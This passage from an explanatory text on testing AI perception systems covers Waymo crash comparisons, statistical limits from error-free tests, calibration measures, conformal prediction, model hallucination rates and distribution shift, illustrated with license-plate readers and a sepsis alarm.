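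Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. People fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because busy districts have more crashes.

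The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is reasonable if the cars replace drivers in general but overstates the cars' advantage if they replace sober taxi drivers. Waymo pools the results from all its software versions, although a major update in effect starts a new record. The comparison also leaves out freeways, from which California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026.

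IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate study that found a similar advantage. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall comparison rested on only 64 crashes, and results varied widely between cities. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers' rate.

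There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category, which includes deaths, are down 95 percent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

At least two people died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars during the period. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. One man died, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, fell into the path of another car, and died in hospital.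 A third person died after the period ended, in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. At the human rate they used, about three deaths would be expected over those miles, and the two that occurred are too close to that number to show anything. With three deaths, including the one in Dallas, Waymo would need about 710 million miles to claim that it does no worse than people. At its pace in the first half of 2026, about 17 million miles a month, it would reach that distance in the second half of 2028 if there were no more deaths. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country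 roads. Other people's driving seems to have caused all three deaths, but Waymo could fairly leave them out only if the human figure also left out deaths in which the driver was merely hit by someone else.

### What crashes reveal about perception

A driverless car's perception software makes many reports on every trip, such as that there is a cyclist ahead or that the light is red. Nobody compares most of these with a reference answer, and a mile without a crash doesn't show that they were true. Very roughly,

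crashes per mile = (perception errors per mile × chance that an error causes a crash) + crashes with other causes

If a car's software overlooks a pedestrian once in 10,000 miles, and one such miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, the car will injure one pedestrian in ten million miles on average. A car that overlooks ten times as many pedestrians would have the same injury record if it drove so cautiously that only one miss in 10,000 led to an injury. A miss may also cause no injury because a second sensor detects the pedestrian or the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

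Many crashes have little to do with what the car perceived. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and from some other direction in 24. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) likewise found in the institute's full study, *Rise of the machines*, that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

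Perception errors may have contributed to a couple of the rear-end crashes. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. If nobody had been following closely, that detection would not have appeared in the crash statistics, even if it was false.

The crash record is therefore good evidence of how safe the whole car is, which is what a passenger cares about. It would be poor evidence for a city that wanted to use the same software to count pedestrians at a crossing. The city would need people to check the software's reports for a random sample of recorded moments.

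### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can use what is known about a system before the test, which the zero-error formula leaves out. The tester starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible error rate, and revises it using the test results. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, so they make up some of the details, and when the test produces no errors, the answer depends heavily on those details.

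Zhao, Salako and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires much less. Their example of a self-driving car that has caused no deaths so far illustrates its four steps.

1. **State what is known.** The assessors are 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means at most *ε* = 1.09 deaths per ten billion miles. They also state a lower limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can always burst.
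2. **State the claim.** They want to be 95 percent sure that the car is no worse than human drivers, whose rate is *p* = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
3. **Find the worst prior.** Many different priors fit the first step, and the method uses the one that makes the claim least probable after the test. It puts the whole 90 percent at *ε*, because a clean record is slightly less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 10 percent just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be for a car that is worse than human drivers.
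4. **Apply Bayes' theorem.** After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

0.9(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The probability that the claim is true reaches 95 percent at about 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. The two results don't mean quite the same thing, because Kalra and Paddock's 95 percent is the rate at which bad cars would fail the test.

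Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior. The assessors were 90 percent sure before the car had driven at all, so the test only had to reduce their doubt from 10 percent to 5. If they had started at 95 percent, the formula would have required no driving, while at 10 percent it would have required 476 million miles, far more than the ordinary method does.

A user therefore needs to know where the 90 percent came from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest drawing on simulations, the history of similar systems that engineers verified in similar ways, and checks on simple backup systems that don't use machine learning. A backup program that stops the car safely may be simple enough to verify, but no simple program can confirm that a blurred character on a plate is a 9. So for many opaque perception systems, the prior has to rest mainly on how similar systems have done. Duede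 would object that one network's successes show little about another's. Assessors who use the method avoid assuming too much about the shape of the prior, but they can still be too confident in the statements they begin with.

A single failure also greatly increases the number of miles required. By the same formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior depends on the evidence, and after a death it is one that places the 90 percent on cars so safe that they would almost never kill anyone. The death is therefore strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

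### Testing rare cases on purpose

All these numbers count only cases of the kind the claim is about. To claim that a plate reader finds at least 99 percent of wanted cars, testers need to test it on 299 wanted cars, and it must find all of them. If one vehicle in 10,000 is wanted, they would have to wait for about three million vehicles to pass, and they would need some way to know which ones were wanted. It is much easier to put the plates of 299 ordinary cars on a test hotlist and drive the cars past the camera in realistic conditions. Testers can measure sensitivity this way because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

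Testers can include a larger share of hazardous cases than occurs naturally and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each error. The weight is the natural share of that kind of case divided by its share in the test.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a car's reports about pedestrians concerns somebody in dark clothes at night, and that the software is wrong about 5 percent of those. A random test of 10,000 reports would include only about ten such cases, and there is a 60 percent chance that the software would get all ten right. If the testers instead choose 5,000 night cases and 5,000 ordinary ones, they will find about 250 errors in the first group. Each counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an error, so together they contribute

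250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00005

or five errors per 100,000 reports. The testers now know that contribution fairly precisely.

The testers know less about the ordinary cases because they checked only half as many. A single error in an ordinary case has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or nearly 2, and counts as much as 999 night errors. Even if the testers find no errors in the ordinary cases, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of about 60 per 100,000 on the error rate in those cases, which is 12 times what the night cases contribute. Oversampling the hazardous cases saves work if the testers already have good reason to think that nearly all the errors occur in them. Otherwise, they still need to check many ordinary cases.

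The weights can also be wrong, or go out of date as the seasons change. But testers can measure how common people in dark clothes are by counting them at a sample of crossings, without checking any of the software's reports.

### Many pictures of the same scene

A camera that produces 30 reports a second reaches 2,995 reports in about 100 seconds. If it is pointed at an empty room all that time and correctly reports that nobody is there, those reports don't establish an error rate below one in 1,000. They are nearly identical, so if the first is right, the rest are almost certain to be right too.

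Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a test contains *n* reports in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group, then

effective number of cases = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

A tester might check the software on 3,000 video frames, 100 from each of 30 clips. If results for frames from the same clip have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 59 independent cases. If the software gets every frame right, the tester can then claim an error rate of at most about 5 percent, whereas 3,000 independent cases would support a limit of 0.1 percent.

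Repetition can exaggerate failures in the same way. The six or more false alerts for one Roseville driver's plate are evidence of only one problem.

Driving has the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, like the conservative Bayesian one, assumes that a failure is equally likely in every mile and that miles are independent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept this as an approximation but note that it may not hold. All the cars in a fleet may also run the same software, so one weakness can affect several at once, as when three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on one day in November 2026.

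A test without errors gives no information about how strongly errors are correlated, so it is safer to count each clip, car or patient as one case, however many pictures there are of it. The 30 clips then support only the claim that the software makes a mistake in at most about 10 percent of clips. This is too strict if the camera will only ever watch that one empty room in the same light, because the repeated frames are then the same cases the software will face in use. But most people who install a camera want to know what the software will report when somebody walks in, and frames of an empty room don't test that.

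## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A toll road operator photographs every car and bills the owner by license plate. Its plate reader gives each reading a confidence between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the chance that the reading is right. If the operator can trust those numbers, it can bill the confident readings immediately and have a clerk look at the other photographs. To test the numbers, the operator has people check 300 readings. The plate reader gave 200 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 150 of those were right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 were right.

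A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches the share of its reports that turn out true. The reader is well calibrated at 0.6 but overconfident at 0.9, where only 75 percent of its readings were right.

### Measuring calibration

Testers usually start with a *reliability diagram*, a graph with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of true reports up the side. If a system is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The toll reader has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one below it, because only 75% of the reports it made with 0.9 confidence were true.

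The *expected calibration error* reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring the direction of the gap and weighting each group by its share of the reports:

(200/300) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (100/300) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The *Brier score* doesn't need groups. For each report, the tester takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the report was true, 0 if it was false) and squares it. At 0.9, a right reading scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The Brier score is the average:

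(150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 300 = 0.22

Lower scores are better. A system that was always certain and always right would score 0, and one that always stated a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so 0.22 is poor.

The score splits into three parts, which help to explain what is wrong:

- *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy: (2/3) × 0.15² = 0.015.
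- *Resolution* measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy, which is 210 out of 300, or 70 percent: (2/3) × 0.05² + (1/3) × 0.10² = 0.005.
- *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Brier score = 0.015 − 0.005 + 0.21 = 0.22

Resolution is subtracted because separating good readings from bad ones improves the score. The toll reader hardly separates them. Its "0.9" readings were right only 15 percentage points more often than its "0.6" readings.

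### Calibrated and nearly useless

A reader that made the same mistakes but always stated a confidence of 0.7 would have a calibration error of zero, because 70 percent of its readings would be right. Its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly better than the first reader's. But because it always states the base rate, which here means the share of all its reports that are true, its confidence wouldn't help the clerk decide which photographs to look at.

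The difference matters once money is at stake. Suppose that a check costs $1 and always settles what the plate is, while a bill to the wrong driver costs $5 to put right. Since a check costs a fifth as much as a wrong bill, the operator checks every reading with a confidence below 0.8. The table compares four readers that each get 210 of the 300 plates right:

| Reader | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost of checks and wrong bills |
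|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 for 200 readings, 0.6 for 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | $350 |
| Corrected | 0.75 for the same 200, 0.6 for 100 | 0 | 0.205 | $300 |
| Constant | 0.7 for all 300 | 0 | 0.21 | $300 |
| Sharper | 0.95 for 200, 0.2 for 100 | 0 | 0.085 | $150 |

With the original reader, the operator sends 200 bills unchecked and expects 20 to be wrong, at a cost of $100. In fact 50 are wrong and cost $250, more than the $200 it would have cost to check them all. With the corrected and constant readers, the operator avoids that mistake, but only by having the clerk check every bill. The sharper reader saves much more because its confidence separates correct readings from wrong ones.

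### Why calibration helps with decisions

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains why acting on calibrated numbers works. It defines a set of reports as calibrated when their stated confidences add up to the number of reports that are true. The confidences for the toll reader's 300 readings add up to 240, but only 210 readings were right.

If a set is calibrated, the user knows how many of its reports will be true but not which ones. That is enough to predict the total cost of relying on them, as long as every error costs the same. Let *C* be that cost, *p*ᵢ the confidence of report *i*, and *y*ᵢ its outcome, which is 1 or 0. Then

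predicted cost = *C* × [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

actual cost = *C* × [(1 − *y*₁) + … + (1 − *y*ₙ)]

and the two are equal if the *p*s and the *y*s have the same total. The operator can therefore compare two policies on paper, and the one with the lower predicted cost will really cost less. If errors differ in cost, the reader has to be calibrated within each set of reports that share the same cost.

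A system is calibrated in the usual sense if 90 percent of its reports at 0.9 confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. This is enough for comparing thresholds, such as "check everything below 0.8", when the costs are the same in every case. It isn't enough for finding the best possible combination of decisions, which, as Höltgen points out, would require a system that is certain about every case and always right.

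Perdomo and Recht, quoted by Höltgen, argued in 2025 that calibration is useful mainly for communication and that beyond this "calibration doesn't mean much". Höltgen replies that of two systems equally good at telling true reports from false ones, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. The toll figures support this, since correcting the original reader saves $50. But they also suggest that miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. Anyone with the track record can treat each 0.9 as 0.75, without access to the system's internals, and then test the correction on fresh cases. Relabelling the original reader's numbers can't make it as good as the sharper reader at telling true reports from false ones.

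### Errors that an overall figure hides

A system can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated under the particular conditions in which it is used. Suppose that of the 100 readings given a confidence of 0.6, 60 came from daytime photographs and 48 of those were right, while 40 came from night photographs and 12 of those were right. Overall, 60 of the 100 were right, which matches the stated confidence. But the system was right 80 percent of the time by day and 30 percent at night, so 0.6 is too low by day and too high at night. If the tester counts day and night separately, the calibration error rises from 0.10 to at least 0.18.

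Testers rarely have enough checked cases to examine every group. One way to choose which to check first, following Höltgen's argument, is to pick those in which errors do more or less harm than usual. If a wrong bill for a truck costs ten times as much as one for a car, the operator should check the reader's calibration on trucks separately. Researchers have also developed methods that adjust a system's confidence so that it is calibrated within many groups at once, a property known as *multicalibration*. Höltgen is lukewarm about adjusting confidence for ever smaller groups, since the result may be little better than stating each group's average.

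The choice of *bins* can also hide errors. Most systems state confidences such as 0.87 or 0.912, and few reports share the same number, so testers group them into ranges, or bins, before comparing confidence with accuracy. If the bins are too wide, opposite errors cancel. Suppose that 90 of the toll reader's 100 readings at 0.6 had been right, instead of 60. With separate bins for 0.9 and 0.6, the calibration error would be 0.20. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.80, so the measured error would be zero.

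Bins that are too narrow inflate the measured calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reader gives 300 readings, all with confidence close to 0.7, and these are sorted into 100 bins of three. The accuracy in each bin can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so chance alone will produce a calibration error of about 0.21. Two suppliers' calibration errors are therefore comparable only if they used similar bins and similar numbers of cases. The Brier score can be calculated without bins, but splitting it into its three parts requires them.

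Very high confidence levels are hard to check however the reports are binned because, as with very low error rates, a few hundred cases may contain no errors.

### From past calibration to future calibration

The operator wants to know about next month's bills, not the 300 readings it has already checked. Höltgen gives a formal reason to expect that calibration will carry over to similar sets of reports. Take any fixed population of reports, and let its average calibration error be the mean confidence minus the share of reports that are true. If someone draws *d* of these reports, the share of all possible samples in which the error is too low by *ε* or more is less than

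exp(−*dε*²/2)

and the same limit applies to samples in which it is too high. Suppose the average error in the whole population is 0.2. A sample that shows an error below 0.05 would be badly misleading, and its error would have to be too low by at least 0.15. With 200 reports, at most about 10.5 percent of possible samples are that misleading. With 500 reports, the figure is about 0.4 percent.

The limit is cautious because it allows for any mixture of confidences. If every report has the same stated confidence, the inequality behind Höltgen's result gives a limit of exp(−2*dε*²) instead. If the toll reader's readings at 0.9 were right 90 percent of the time, fewer than one in 8,000 samples of 200 readings would show an accuracy of 75 percent or less, so the operator can rule out bad luck.

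The argument assumes that the sample is unbiased, as a random draw is, and that future reports come from the same population. A reader may therefore lose its calibration in new conditions. Höltgen doesn't claim to have solved the old problem of why the future should resemble the past. His average also lets overconfidence in some reports cancel underconfidence in others, so applying the limit to each level of confidence separately is safer.

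### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Some systems state no confidence, or state one that nobody trusts. *Conformal prediction* can still provide a guarantee by replacing the single answer with a set that contains the right answer at least, say, 90 percent of the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) presents a version that works with opaque systems. It needs a system whose answers vary when someone repeats the question, as those of AI chat models usually do. Suppose the toll operator uses such a model and already knows the plate numbers in 99 photographs.

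1. **Rank the answers.** The operator asks the model ten times about each photograph and ranks the answers from most to least frequent.
2. **Score the photographs.** Each score is the rank of the right answer. Say that the right plate comes first for 80 photographs, second for 12 and third for five, and never appears for the other two, which count as infinitely bad.
3. **Find the threshold.** The operator puts the *n* scores in order, from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the failure rate it will accept. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th score is 2.
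4. **Build the set.** For each new photograph, the operator asks ten times and keeps the two most frequent answers.

If the new photograph is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which means it isn't above the threshold. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, although a worse model needs larger sets.

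To be "like the other 99", the cases must be *exchangeable*, which means that the probability of any set of results doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Random draws from the same month of traffic are exchangeable. The condition fails if somebody picked the test photographs because they were hard, or if the supplier updates the model after the test.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of checked cases, 99 for a failure rate of 1 percent. Even then, it is an average over the test samples that the operator might have drawn. With 50 checked cases and a target of 90 percent, Mouzouni calculates that about one operator in nine would end up with sets that contain the right answer less than 85 percent of the time. (The calculation is for scores without ties.)

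### What the guarantee covers

Mouzouni tried the method on five models from 2025, using written questions about mathematics, general knowledge, films and programming. For each model and test, he calculated a "reliability level", an estimate of how often the most frequent answer alone is acceptable. In the toll example it would be 80/(99 + 1), or 80 percent. The levels ranged from 66.5 percent for GPT-4.1-nano, on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, to 96.8 percent for the larger GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test with open-ended answers. The highest figure is the least trustworthy because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers on that test, which Mouzouni acknowledges. The other four tests used answer keys or ran the code.

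A set of the model's own answers cannot include a right answer that the model never gives, so Mouzouni adds a flag meaning "none of these" after the last answer in the ranking. The guarantee is that, at least 90 percent of the time, the set will contain an acceptable answer or, if the model gave none, the flag.

This makes the guarantee easy to satisfy but sometimes hard to use. If the model gives the same answer all ten times, the flag ranks second, so with a threshold of 2 every unanimous answer carries a flag, including the correct ones. This happened with GPT-4.1 on three of the five tests, where 72 to 90 percent of questions carried the flag. On the programming test, the sets contained a working solution for about 71 percent of the problems, but the guarantee held for 96 percent once flags counted. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee is weak for individual items in such cases and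 recommends looking at the reliability level instead.

Even without the flag, the 90 percent applies to all cases together, so coverage could be 95 percent by day and 60 percent at night. No method can guarantee coverage for each case without further assumptions. Testers can set separate thresholds for day and night, but then they need enough checked photographs of each.

Mouzouni did not test images, so it is unclear how well repeating a question works for them. A model that keeps making the same mistake, as models often did in the path-tracing test, will look certain of it, and asking more times will make it look more certain. Agreement between different models seems to be a better sign of accuracy. Based on Shi and colleagues' clicking tasks, a user could reasonably assign a confidence of 0.94 to answers on which all three models were close together and 0.73 to the others, until new results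 suggested otherwise.

### Answering less and erring less

A system can also decline to report when its confidence is low. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls this *selective prediction*. The system makes fewer errors but gives fewer answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well its confidence separates true reports from false ones.

If the original toll reader reports every plate, 90 of its 300 readings are wrong, or 30 percent. If it reports only those with a stated confidence of 0.9, 50 of 200 are wrong, or 25 percent. It drops 60 right readings to avoid 40 wrong ones. The sharper reader drops only 20 right readings to avoid 80 wrong ones, and its error rate falls to 5 percent. Better calibration would not help the original reader here, because changing 0.9 to 0.75 leaves the same 200 readings ranked highest, and a quarter of them are still wrong. Rabanser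 makes the general point that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a system ranks its cases.

A supplier can reach almost any error rate by making its system answer only the easiest cases, so an error rate means little without the share of cases the system answered. Rabanser also describes a more deliberate abuse, in which an organisation trains a model to understate its confidence as a way to deny people a service, while the model's overall accuracy stays high. A calibration check can expose this if somebody checks the cases the system declined, because reports with low stated confidence will be true more often than that confidence implies.

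### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often general-purpose AI models guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Its test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

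This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rate on the test was 4 percent, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

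The rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the easier questions, so its later results for GPT-6.2 Astra do not show that the model got worse.

A user who has just received an answer needs a different figure, the share of the model's definite answers that are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 57 percent, among the higher ones, but about 87 percent of its definite answers would be right. A hypothetical model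 that knew the answers to only 40 percent of the questions and guessed wrongly on a tenth of the rest would have a hallucination rate of 10 percent, yet about 87 percent of its definite answers would also be right (40 out of 46).

The way testers score a model affects whether guessing pays. If they count only right answers, a guess can never lower the score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

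*k* / (*k* + 1)

The net score appears to use *k* = 1, which means a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That would be far too often for the toll operator, because sending an unchecked bill makes sense only when the probability of being right is above 0.8, which corresponds to *k* = 4.

These figures measure factual recall, not perception. How often a model invents the date of a court case may not predict how often it guesses at a blurred license plate. To measure this for a plate reader, testers could photograph cars whose plates they know, select the pictures in which no person can read the characters, and count how often the reader returns a wrong plate instead of none.

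## When conditions change after testing, by chance or by design

A city that tests its plate reader in June will still be using it in December, perhaps with a longer hotlist and newer software. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases in the track record and the cases the system handles in use. It weakens the second premise of the argument from past accuracy, that the new case is like the checked ones. A software update weakens the third premise, that the system is still the same.

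### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort shifts by what has changed:

- *Different inputs* (covariate shift). More of the photographs come from night traffic, but any given photograph still has the same right answer.
- *Different base rates* (label shift). The police add thousands of plates to the hotlist, so a larger share of passing cars is wanted, although wanted cars look the same as before.
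- *A changed relation between input and truth* (concept shift). A state that has only ever printed the digit 0 starts to issue plates with the letter O in the same shape. A photograph that the software would have read correctly last year now has a different right answer.

Real changes often combine these. Hatherley (2025) gives medical examples in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Richer people may move into a poor district and bring different illnesses with them. News coverage of a celebrity's rare disease may lead many more people to get tested for it. In that last case, the inputs change, and the base rate among those tested probably falls because many of the newcomers are healthy.

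### Familiar cases in new proportions

Suppose a plate reader is right on 98 percent of photographs by day and 80 percent at night. If 10 percent of the test photographs come from the night, its score is

0.90 × 98 + 0.10 × 80 = 96.2 percent

If 40 percent of the photographs in use come from the night, its accuracy is

0.60 × 98 + 0.40 × 80 = 90.8 percent

The error rate has more than doubled, from 3.8 to 9.2 percent. As with the June and December traffic, a tester who has separate results for each condition can calculate the new rate from the new mix of conditions.

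This doesn't work for kinds of cases the test left out. Suppose that 5 percent of the plates in use have snow on them and the test had none, while the other 95 percent are divided between day and night as before. The clean plates contribute 0.95 × 90.8, or about 86.3 percentage points, to overall accuracy. The snowy plates contribute anything from zero to 5 points, so the tester can tell from the record only that overall accuracy is between 86.3 and 91.3 percent. Even thousands more clean plates wouldn't narrow that range, so the tester needs to check some snowy ones. If the software reads 29 of them correctly in a row, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misreads at most about one snowy plate in ten, which cuts the range from 5 points to half a point.

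### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Many American hospitals have used a program from the medical records company Epic to estimate whether a patient has or will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues checked the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7 percent).

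Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. At Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the program raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays, yet it found 33 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were right.

A lower base rate could explain a low share of correct alerts, but not the fall in the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on how many patients are ill. Either the program was worse at distinguishing Michigan's septic patients from the others, or the two tests weren't measuring the same thing. Sepsis has several definitions, and doctors disagree about when it begins, so some of the gap may come from differences in the reference answers. In either case, the local figure is the useful one for a hospital deciding whether to respond to an alert. A silent run could have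 supplied that figure before any nurse saw an alert.

### Estimating accuracy without new reference answers

New reference answers take time to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from only the new inputs and the system's reports. Each method assumes that something has stayed the same since testing.

When only the inputs have changed, testers can reweight their old results to fit the new mix, as in the calculation for night photographs. This assumes that accuracy within each kind of case has not changed, and it doesn't work for snowy plates, because testers have no old results for them.

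If only the base rate has changed, testers can work out the new one from how often the system reports a target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) develop this approach in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. For yes-or-no reports, the formula is

new base rate = (share of "yes" reports − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose software monitors shops after closing time and reports whether a clip shows a person. Its sensitivity is 95 percent and its specificity is 98 percent. In a new shop it reports a person in 11.3 percent of clips, so the base rate there is (0.113 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 10 percent. So about 84 percent of its reports of a person are true.

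A third method uses stated confidence. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the system's accuracy on those cases. If a reader was right on 92 percent of the checked plates, and 92 percent of them had confidence above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If only 85 percent of next month's readings are above 0.6, the method predicts 85 percent accuracy. It did better than earlier methods in their experiments, but it fails if the system's confidence doesn't drop when it makes new mistakes.

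No method of this sort can work for every shift. Suppose that people really appear in only 3 percent of clips from the new shop, and that most of the false reports come from lifelike mannequins, which staff move during the day. Specificity has fallen to about 91 percent, but the software still reports a person in 11.3 percent of clips. Only 25 percent of those reports are true, instead of 84 percent. If two shops produce the same images and the same reports, any method that uses only those must give both shops the same estimate, even if the figures are people in one and mannequins in the other. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this point and conclude that every such method relies on assumptions about the shift, stated or not.

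The shop owner can find out which is true by checking 20 of the reported clips. About 17 should show a person if the first estimate is right, and about five if the mannequins are causing false reports.

A few local checks can also show how far an older guarantee still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) put a range around each error rate of a vision system and calculate how safe the whole machine would be in the worst case within those ranges. In a new environment, they collect data with the true answers and calculate the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old ranges.

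Suppose a robot is safe enough as long as its camera software is wrong between 2 and 6 percent of the time, the range found in testing. In a new building, 200 checks turn up eight errors. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the checks, the probability that the true rate is still within the range is about 84 percent. With 20 errors, it would be about 1 percent, too low for anyone to rely on the old guarantee there.

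### Confidence in new conditions

Calibration can survive a change in conditions if the system's confidence changes with them. Suppose a license plate reader is correct on 98 percent of daytime photographs and 80 percent of night photographs. If it reports a confidence of 0.98 by day and 0.80 at night, it stays calibrated when the share of night photographs rises from 10 to 40 percent. If it reports 0.962 for every photograph, which was its average accuracy in the test, it becomes overconfident by more than five percentage points because its average accuracy falls to 0.908.

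When only the base rate changes, the user can correct the confidence with Bayes' theorem. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a system gives an alert a confidence of 0.80, based on tests in which 1 case in 100 was a target. If only 1 case in 1,000 is a target where the system is used, the confidence for the same alert should be about 0.28.

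Changed inputs are harder to correct for. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on photographs they had increasingly degraded with blur, noise and other damage. Both accuracy and calibration declined as the damage increased. Adjusting a network's confidence using clean photographs made it well calibrated on other clean photographs but helped much less on damaged ones. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks generally worked best.

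Results for later networks are more encouraging than the 2019 result. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated less under shift in the newest image classifiers of the time, and that a network's design seemed to matter more than its size. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tu and colleagues found that models trained on both pictures and text were not well calibrated to begin with, but that a simple adjustment made on one collection of pictures also improved their calibration on quite different ones. But all three studies used shifts for which the researchers had the right answers, and a user whose pictures have changed in some other way still has to check a sample.

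### What monitors notice

People may not realise that conditions have changed. An *input monitor* compares incoming images with those in the test and raises an alarm when they differ, for example in brightness or sharpness. It can detect a big change quickly. If the share of photographs taken at night rises from 10 to 40 percent, the expected number in a batch of 50 rises from about five to about 20.

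An input monitor would miss the new letter O, because the photographs look the same as before. It may also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as fresh paint on the road behind every plate. Users can also monitor the system's reports and investigate any sudden rise in the share of alerts. But the owner of the shop with the mannequins could easily have attributed the reports to a change in the base rate.

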